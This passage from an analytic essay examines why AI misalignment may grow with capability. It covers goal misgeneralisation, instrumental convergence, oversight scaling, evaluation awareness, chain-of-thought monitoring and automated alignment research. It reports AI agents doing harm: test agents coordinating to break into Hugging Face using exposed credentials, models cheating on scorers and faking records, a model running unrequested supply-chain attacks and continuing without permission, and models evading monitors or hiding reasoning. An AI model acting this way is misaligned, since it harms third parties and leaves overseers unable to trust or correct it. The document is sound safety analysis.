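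A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to reach the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

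A better learner finds more ways to exploit a flawed reward, but it may also be better at working out what its developers meant. That should make some wrong generalisations less likely, though a system can understand what people want and still not do it.

Modern language models are trained on many tasks that a computer scores, so they too can learn to score well without doing the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looks for this in its cybersecurity tests. It counts as cheating any forbidden or out-of-scope action a model takes to achieve its task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests.

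### What capability adds to each failure

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages. A more capable agent makes plans that are more likely to succeed, including plans that nobody wanted. An agent that can work for days has time to get past obstacles that would stop an agent limited to an hour. Users who trust an agent give it passwords, money and control over other software, so a mistake that once would only have spoiled a document can now delete a database. A flaw that comes from training will be in every copy of the agent that developers run.

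Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to inferring greater danger from greater capability alone. They argue that the danger from systems that act on their own also depends on autonomy, access, persistence, strategic skill and the weakness of safeguards. Their objection is fair, and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. But people tend to give more freedom to systems that do good work, so autonomy and access usually grow with capability.

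Anthropic made this argument about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the April 2026 system card, quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the company called the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin" but said it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to ...".

Anthropic compared Claude Mythos to an experienced mountain guide, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026). An experienced guide is more careful than a beginner, but clients hire experienced guides for more dangerous climbs, and the extra danger can outweigh the extra care. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, gives three reasons why the same could be true of Mythos. It can do more harm when it acts badly, its methods are harder for a person to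 follow at a glance, and people have an incentive to supervise it less. Anthropic also noted in a risk report that the model's skill at programming and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions.

The two claims are compatible because the first is about how the model tends to behave and the second is about what could happen when it behaves badly. The "greatest" risk so far can still be small, and METR judged that Anthropic's models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The claim of good alignment is harder to check. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), warns that such a model has every incentive and the ability to look aligned, and Redwood Research has questioned how reliable Anthropic's assessment was.

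### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that smarter systems need not acquire better goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and that skill can serve a harmful goal as well as a good one.

Some philosophers object to the orthogonality thesis because they think a being intelligent enough to understand morality would have a reason to act on it. This may be true of people, but a machine could know what is right without that knowledge affecting its choices. The thesis concerns only whether an intelligent system can have bad goals, not how likely it is to have them. The goals of real systems are not random, because developers choose the training data and rewards.

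A second argument is that many different goals could lead to similar dangerous behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal was to play chess well. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines and acquire resources, because doing so would help it play more chess. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. The things he listed as useful for almost any goal include staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming smarter and acquiring resources. If the argument is right, a more capable system could misbehave in ways that a weaker one would not, because the weaker one would neither see how these things could help it nor be able to get them.

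The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the argument with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards actions that preserve those desires, leave less to chance and give them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards anything else on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

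One reply is that developers don't give systems random goals. They train them to complete long, difficult tasks, and more time, information and access help with most of those. This supports the claim that an agent struggling with a hard task on a computer network will often find it useful to gain more access, which is a narrower claim than Omohundro's. The reply does not show that the agent will seek control of anything beyond that. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat the argument as conditional, writing that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

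### Consistent errors and random ones

These arguments assume that an AI system pursues some goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far the errors of current models fit that picture. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too high, its error is all bias. If it instead reads 2 kg too high half the time and 2 kg too low the other half, its average squared error is the same, but it is all variance. An AI system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show bias, while one that failed in a different way each time would show variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

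The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each item at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers split the answers to each question into those with shorter and longer reasoning, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer ones, although accuracy was about the same.

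Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

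Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the assumption that a smarter system is automatically more single-minded. A larger model can be more incoherent and still have less error overall, because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose one model has an error of 40, of which 10 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 10, of which 6 is variance. The larger model's incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the smaller one, but it has less variance (6 instead of 10) and less of the remaining error (4 instead of 30).

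Random failures can also do serious harm, since a system with wide access can delete important files in a single error, but they are easier to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent often can't use this method in the real world, because it may be unable to undo an action and try again.

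An important limit, which the study acknowledges, is that its tasks had clear right answers, so there was little chance of a flawed reward. The study raises the concern that where the training objective itself is wrong, that flaw would become the main source of error as models improve and other errors shrink. The models tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

*Overview*, another unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. With thirty times as much use, the number of destructive actions would still be about the same as before. The improvement has not been steady. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the newer Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

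### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an independent account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

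OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified security flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were told that any other method would fail. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work.

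An estimated 30% to 40% of the practice programs could not be beaten through the specified flaw, though the benchmark's creators had not intended this. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

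The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking the practice programs, and could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways around it.

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records that would reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and they later reached private databases and repositories. About 700 agents took part. Most stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By then, the agents had not found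 a general way to fool the scorer.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
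| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so answers would have been of little use to them.

This reading is plausible but not certain. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader called for investigators to have full access and editorial independence.

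The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started. But more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began soon joined in. The simple example above treats each failure as separate, whereas here one agent's misbehaviour made others more likely to misbehave in the same way, and made them more effective. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. A few hundred cooperating agents can therefore do much more harm than the same number failing separately.

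The agents in this incident sought credentials and control of other computers to pursue a goal unrelated to power, much as instrumental convergence predicts. But they did not always try to keep themselves running. Some agreed to end their runs early to help the group, including one with a very large budget left. Many of those that agreed had little to lose, since they thought the scorer would reject their work anyway. An agent that values continued operation only as a means has no reason to protect it once something else serves its goal better.

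According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but most of those active at the time joined anyway. This fits the orthogonality thesis, because knowing that the attack was wrong did not stop them. However, at least one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was malicious and decided not to take part.

In these failures, hundreds of agents pursued the same unintended aim for days, whereas Hägele and colleagues found scattered failures. The shared aim fits their warning about flawed objectives better than their main result. The agents also tested and corrected one another's ideas, which may have removed some of the random error that would have derailed each one alone.

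### Did the next model behave better?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its system card, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. It tested both models on a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026) reports that Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73. That is about 1 in 1,600 tasks for Astra and 1 in 740 for Sol. At these rates, Astra would receive as many flags as Sol did if it were given slightly more than twice as many tasks.

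Astra improved on Sol much more in tests that resembled the Hugging Face incident than in realistic work settings. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that misbehaviour in a trap built around ExploitGym fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. In realistic work settings, the rate fell only to a half or a third of its previous level, and the rate of less severe misbehaviour barely changed. The post argues that OpenAI trained away the behaviour that had embarrassed it without fixing the cause. The numbers fit that explanation, but the trap also gave a stronger temptation than ordinary work does, so there was more room for improvement.

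AISI got a very different result when it tested whether the models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Socket adds that Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission but continued without getting it.

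| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trap built around ExploitGym (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying misaligned instructions on a message board (OpenAI) | 52% | 0% |
| Severe flags in simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Unrequested supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The environment was simulated, so the attacks harmed nobody, though Transformer describes it as similar to the settings where that summer's real incidents occurred. Because of these test conditions, the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

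The result also doesn't separate willingness from skill. If AISI counted only completed attacks, a less capable model that tried just as often would score lower. Astra may have been more willing to attack than Sol, or just better at it. Either way, the people who depend on the software would face more successful attacks. The OpenAI results have a different weakness, which is that Astra often recognises it is being tested.

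Whether misbehaviour becomes more or less frequent as models improve depends on what one measures. Newer models usually do better on tests of known problems, but the improvement is uneven, and they sometimes do worse in settings where greater skill gives them new ways to misbehave.

### Misaligned goals, eagerness or faulty tests

One explanation for these cases is that the tests were badly set up. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a shared software store that let them communicate. In July, agents in a routine AISI test acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI reports that AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the cybersecurity filters. It also reports that 2 of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

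Unclear rules might explain some of this behaviour. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra safety concerns* (2026) describes simulated security challenges in which Astra left the permitted scope in only 2 of 500 runs after researchers rewrote the rules to forbid it more explicitly. But AISI's instructions had already listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were not, and the ExploitGym agents discussed the limits on their task at length. The set-ups gave the agents opportunities to break the rules, and the impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for another way, but this does not explain why so many broke rules they had recognised.

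Another explanation is that the agents were over-eager, pursuing their assigned task without enough regard for anything else. Anthropic uses the word "reckless" for similar behaviour in Mythos Preview. This explanation fits the Hugging Face agents well, because nearly all of them were looking for information about the scorer, and interest in the attack fell when it produced nothing useful for that purpose. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, but all the reasoning METR saw about tampering was aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. METR found no evidence of a larger plan, although it did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

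Eagerness to complete their own tasks doesn't explain why agents gave up their chance of passing to help strangers. One OpenAI researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to work with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they followed requests from the message board. If so, the agents had learned to cooperate with partners their developers chose, but wrongly generalised this to any agent that asked. Their focus on the scorer also looks like the result of a flawed reward, which made passing the test matter more than doing the task.

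The agents could therefore have been both over-eager and misaligned. They were misaligned in the sense used here because they did things that neither their developers nor their users intended. The cases do not show that the agents had goals of their own that lasted from one task to the next, but the premise that capability increases harm does not depend on such goals. A weaker agent given the same impossible task would probably have given up or submitted a bad answer, while these agents were skilled enough to break into another company.

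The explanations imply different things about ordinary use. If faulty tests were the main cause, such behaviour should be rare outside them, although workplaces also have impossible tasks, unclear permissions and forgotten passwords. If training was the main cause, better test environments would not fix the problem. Running the same agents on solvable tasks with the same access would help show which matters more. METR could not experiment on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

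## Why misalignment becomes harder to detect and correct

The fifth premise is that prevention may not keep pace with capability. Developers can only correct behaviour that somebody recognises as wrong. People or automated graders judge a system's output during training, and testers judge its behaviour before release. Both kinds of judgement become less reliable when the work exceeds the judge's ability, and a capable system may also notice that it is being tested.

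### Work that the judge can't follow

Suppose an AI system rewrites a bank's payment software and submits a change of 40,000 lines. An engineer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 100 hours to read it all. She runs the automated tests, reads the parts that look risky and asks the system to explain the rest. Everything seems fine, but she can't rule out a fault that affects one payment in a million. If the AI's developer uses her verdict to train the system, the system gets the same reward for code whose faults she missed as for correct code.

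*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why training AI systems on human approval makes their remaining errors harder to find. The training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't, so reviewers could report fewer problems each year while the serious ones remained. AI systems can also make mistakes that people rarely make, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an AI writing a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

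Some very difficult work is easy to judge. A proof can run to thousands of steps, but if the system writes it in Lean, a computer can check every step, and people only have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and those without them "fuzzy". Many fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, cause no trouble. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment research has many tasks like this.

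Developers can measure a model's programming ability by counting the problems it solves, but they can't safely test whether a system would abuse great power by giving it that power. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as behaviour in tests, signals from inside the network and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to a more powerful system. Scientists can get such judgements wrong for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous system.

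Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but the engineer reviewing the payment software has no such prior knowledge to check the work against.

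### Amplified oversight

Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge well alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods, which differ in how the AI systems interact and what information they can see. Four of them could help the engineer.

The simplest approach is AI critique, in which the engineer gives the code change to a second model and asks it to find faults. It might find that two payments arriving at the same moment can both draw on the same balance. She can confirm this in a few minutes, although she might never have found it herself. But if the critic finds nothing, she learns much less, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code and has the same blind spots.

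In a debate, one AI argues that the change is safe and another argues that it isn't. Each attacks the other's claims until the dispute comes down to something the engineer can settle, such as whether the program checks the balance before or after it sends the money. She picks a winner, and the developer rewards that side. Proponents hope that a false claim is hard to defend against an opponent that knows as much as the AI making it.

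Task decomposition breaks the question "Is this change safe?" into smaller ones, such as whether each function matches its description and whether an outsider can reach any of them. People or trusted models answer the small questions, and someone combines the answers. A related method, recursive reward modelling, trains AI to predict human judgements, uses those predictions to train a more capable system, and repeats the process. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the small questions will still need judgement on which experts disagree. The answers can also be hard to combine, since two functions that each work correctly can fail together.

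Weak-to-strong training instead accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes. The developer trains a strong model on the verdicts of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor. If the engineer's past verdicts were mostly right, a model that understands code better than she does might work out what she was looking for and correctly judge cases she would get wrong. It might instead learn to predict her verdicts, including her mistakes. Either model would give the same verdict on every case she judges correctly.

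How well all of these methods work depends on how far the system is ahead of its overseer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which weak language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions, but oversight failed when the gap in capability became too large.

### How oversight changes with the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini". They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale and compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. A gap of 400 points there means users would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

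| Game | The opponent's aim | The overseer's task | Projected success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate villagers without being identified | Five villagers identify the attacker by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince the judge of an assigned answer | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful flaw in a program | Spot the flaw | 10.0% |
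| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate does hardly better than chance. Debate still looks far better than the rest because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Engels and colleagues projected the percentages from lines they fitted to the results. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest reviewers. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot.

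The projections already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. This narrows the capability gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. If five steps each independently have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 77%. Engels and colleagues found that more steps help when the game favours the overseer, while a single step is best when it favours the opponent.

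More encouragingly, in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved a model's performance as an overseer more than as an opponent. If this holds more widely, then as both sides improve, overseers would do better against opponents that stay a fixed distance ahead in general ability. The danger would then come mainly from the gap widening, for instance if each new model were a bigger improvement than the last.

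These games are much simpler than real oversight. The opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to, and pretending to escape from a company in a story is very different from doing it. The debates also depended on the two debaters really opposing each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The figures therefore don't estimate how often a company would lose control of a real system, but they do show that a method can work between similar models and fail when one is far more capable.

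### Models that recognise tests

Even a judge who understands everything a model does can draw the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, the classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this alone doesn't show that they act on it.

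It is less clear whether evaluation awareness rises steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a predictable trend across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) examined more sizes within each model family and found that the trend was uneven or reversed, so no simple law fits.

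Size may also change how models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that smaller models rely on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about its content. A tester can easily change the format, but removing every implausible detail from a long scenario is much harder. The models in these studies are far weaker than the leading ones, so the results are only a rough guide to how leading models behave.

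OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more direct evidence. In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the real tasks was 0.76%. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%.

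Apollo's results show how a model's awareness of being tested weakens a test. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that because Astra showed so much of this awareness, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

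OpenAI checked whether Astra did better in the coding simulation because it recognised that it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than the other model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the check could not detect that.

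Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's test of supply-chain attacks, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they took forbidden actions. A model that attacks when it believes it is in a simulation is therefore still dangerous if it can be wrong about that.

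### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor, usually another AI, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring is most useful when actions alone are ambiguous. For instance, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its reasoning might reveal whether it lacked the skills or failed on purpose. But the method works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

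OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The evidence came from both ordinary conditions and adversarial ones, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors.

Under ordinary conditions, when nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, monitors that read only the reasoning still learned less from Astra than from Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. The difference narrowed but didn't disappear when both models reasoned at length. In one test, something in the prompt had influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse with Astra.

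One adversarial test measured how well models can make their written reasoning follow an arbitrary rule set by a user, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Following such a rule is harmless, but a model that can do so might also be able to write reasoning that misleads a monitor.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a reconstructed copy of OpenAI's systems and conceal the sabotage. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that had access only to its reasoning. It almost never got past a specialised monitor that had access to everything, though it sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from raising the most urgent alarm. These results mainly show how well Astra can hide its actions when ordered to, and they don't show how often it would do so without being told to. However,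 OpenAI did see some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because a monitor was present.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The risk may therefore be limited to tasks Astra can do without writing down its reasoning, but the range of such tasks is growing. AISI's tests suggest that the length of tasks models can complete this way may have increased about tenfold. If future models become harder to monitor at a similar rate, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitoring systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

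OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has so much control over its reasoning, but is quite confident that the model's new architecture is not the cause. That architecture, a looped Transformer, runs information through the same part of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing anything. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

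### How misalignment could pass to the next system

When AI helps to build AI, a fault in one system could affect its successors. At the extreme, Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every later one, though he does not estimate how likely this is. The AI would have to aim to do this, have enough influence over its successor's training and escape notice.

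Bowkis and colleagues describe how errors can spread without any bad intent. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people assess whether the next is safe. If nobody notices an error in an assessment, a misaligned agent passes and then helps assess its successor.

Errors can also come from treating studies as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing forms of debate and decomposition have no good way to account for this.

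Even a small risk adds up over many generations. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. If each round of oversight has a chance p of failing, and a failure permanently ends human control, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is:

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, this falls to one half after about 69 rounds; if p is 10%, after about seven. Sixty-nine rounds would take more than 34 years with a new generation every six months, but less than six years with one every month. Shorter generations therefore use up the same margin of safety faster, even if oversight gets no worse. The formula assumes a constant risk and no second chances, and either assumption may be wrong.

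Training data could also carry traits from one model to another, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model is told to be, for example, obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. Researchers train a "student" model on those numbers, which contain no mention of cats, and the student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and a small open one. They also found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in this way, even though people who inspected the training data would see only numbers.

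There are reasons to doubt that this would happen between generations of leading systems. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so a successor built on a new base might be protected. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method that trains only a small set of parameters added to the model. If that is right, other training methods might not produce it. The researchers also gave the teachers their traits on purpose, and the idea that an AI would deliberately plant its goals in a successor remains hypothetical.

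### Automated alignment research

AI that can do capabilities research may also be able to do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs).

For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

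The best methods reduced all ten problems. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight alignment researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

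Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck, but being able to make so many attempts is an advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

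Another experiment is closer to overseeing a stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore help align a slightly stronger one, at least on problems researchers already know how to measure. The audit covered only the ten chosen problems, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

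A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the cheating affected the reported results. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so the figure includes only cheating that this model could recognise. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more aggressively could tamper with the scoring or hide their cheating better.

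### Whether AI can be trusted to check AI

An obvious objection is that this plan is circular, because developers who can't tell whether an AI is aligned also can't tell whether to trust its alignment research. The usual reply is that checking work can be easier than producing it. The engineer can confirm a fault that she would not have found, and a computer can verify a proof that no person could have written. Similarly, Chen and colleagues did not have to trust their agents' judgement, because a separate test showed whether each method worked.

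This is a good reply wherever a reliable test exists. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because they could be tested reliably, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that automated research is more dangerous where human judgement is flawed. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Agents may quickly find ways to reduce a known problem while people still struggle to decide whether the tests cover every problem that matters.

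Some failures have not been seen yet, or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark for them. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

Human researchers also make mistakes, so the argument depends on whether more mistakes would go unnoticed in research done by AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find, but they support this mainly with argument. They suggest testing it on tasks that only experts can judge. If non-experts with AI help reached the same verdicts as the experts, that would be evidence for amplified oversight.

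*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving overseers better tools. But better tools help only if companies use them, and a company that is able to check the work might still skip it to save money and avoid delaying its next model.

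## How misuse grows with capability

Misuse can occur without any failure of oversight, since the AI system may be doing exactly what its user wants. Greater capability can make misuse worse by letting more people do harm that previously required expertise, as when a model coaches a beginner through a known kind of attack. It can also let experts do harm that nobody could do before, as when a model helps a specialist design a new kind of weapon.

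Misuse by beginners and misuse by state weapons programmes call for different safeguards. Many beginners would probably give up if a model refused to help them or if they couldn't get the materials. A state weapons programme has money, time and its own experts, so it can look for ways around a refusal or train a model itself.

### A small uplift for many people

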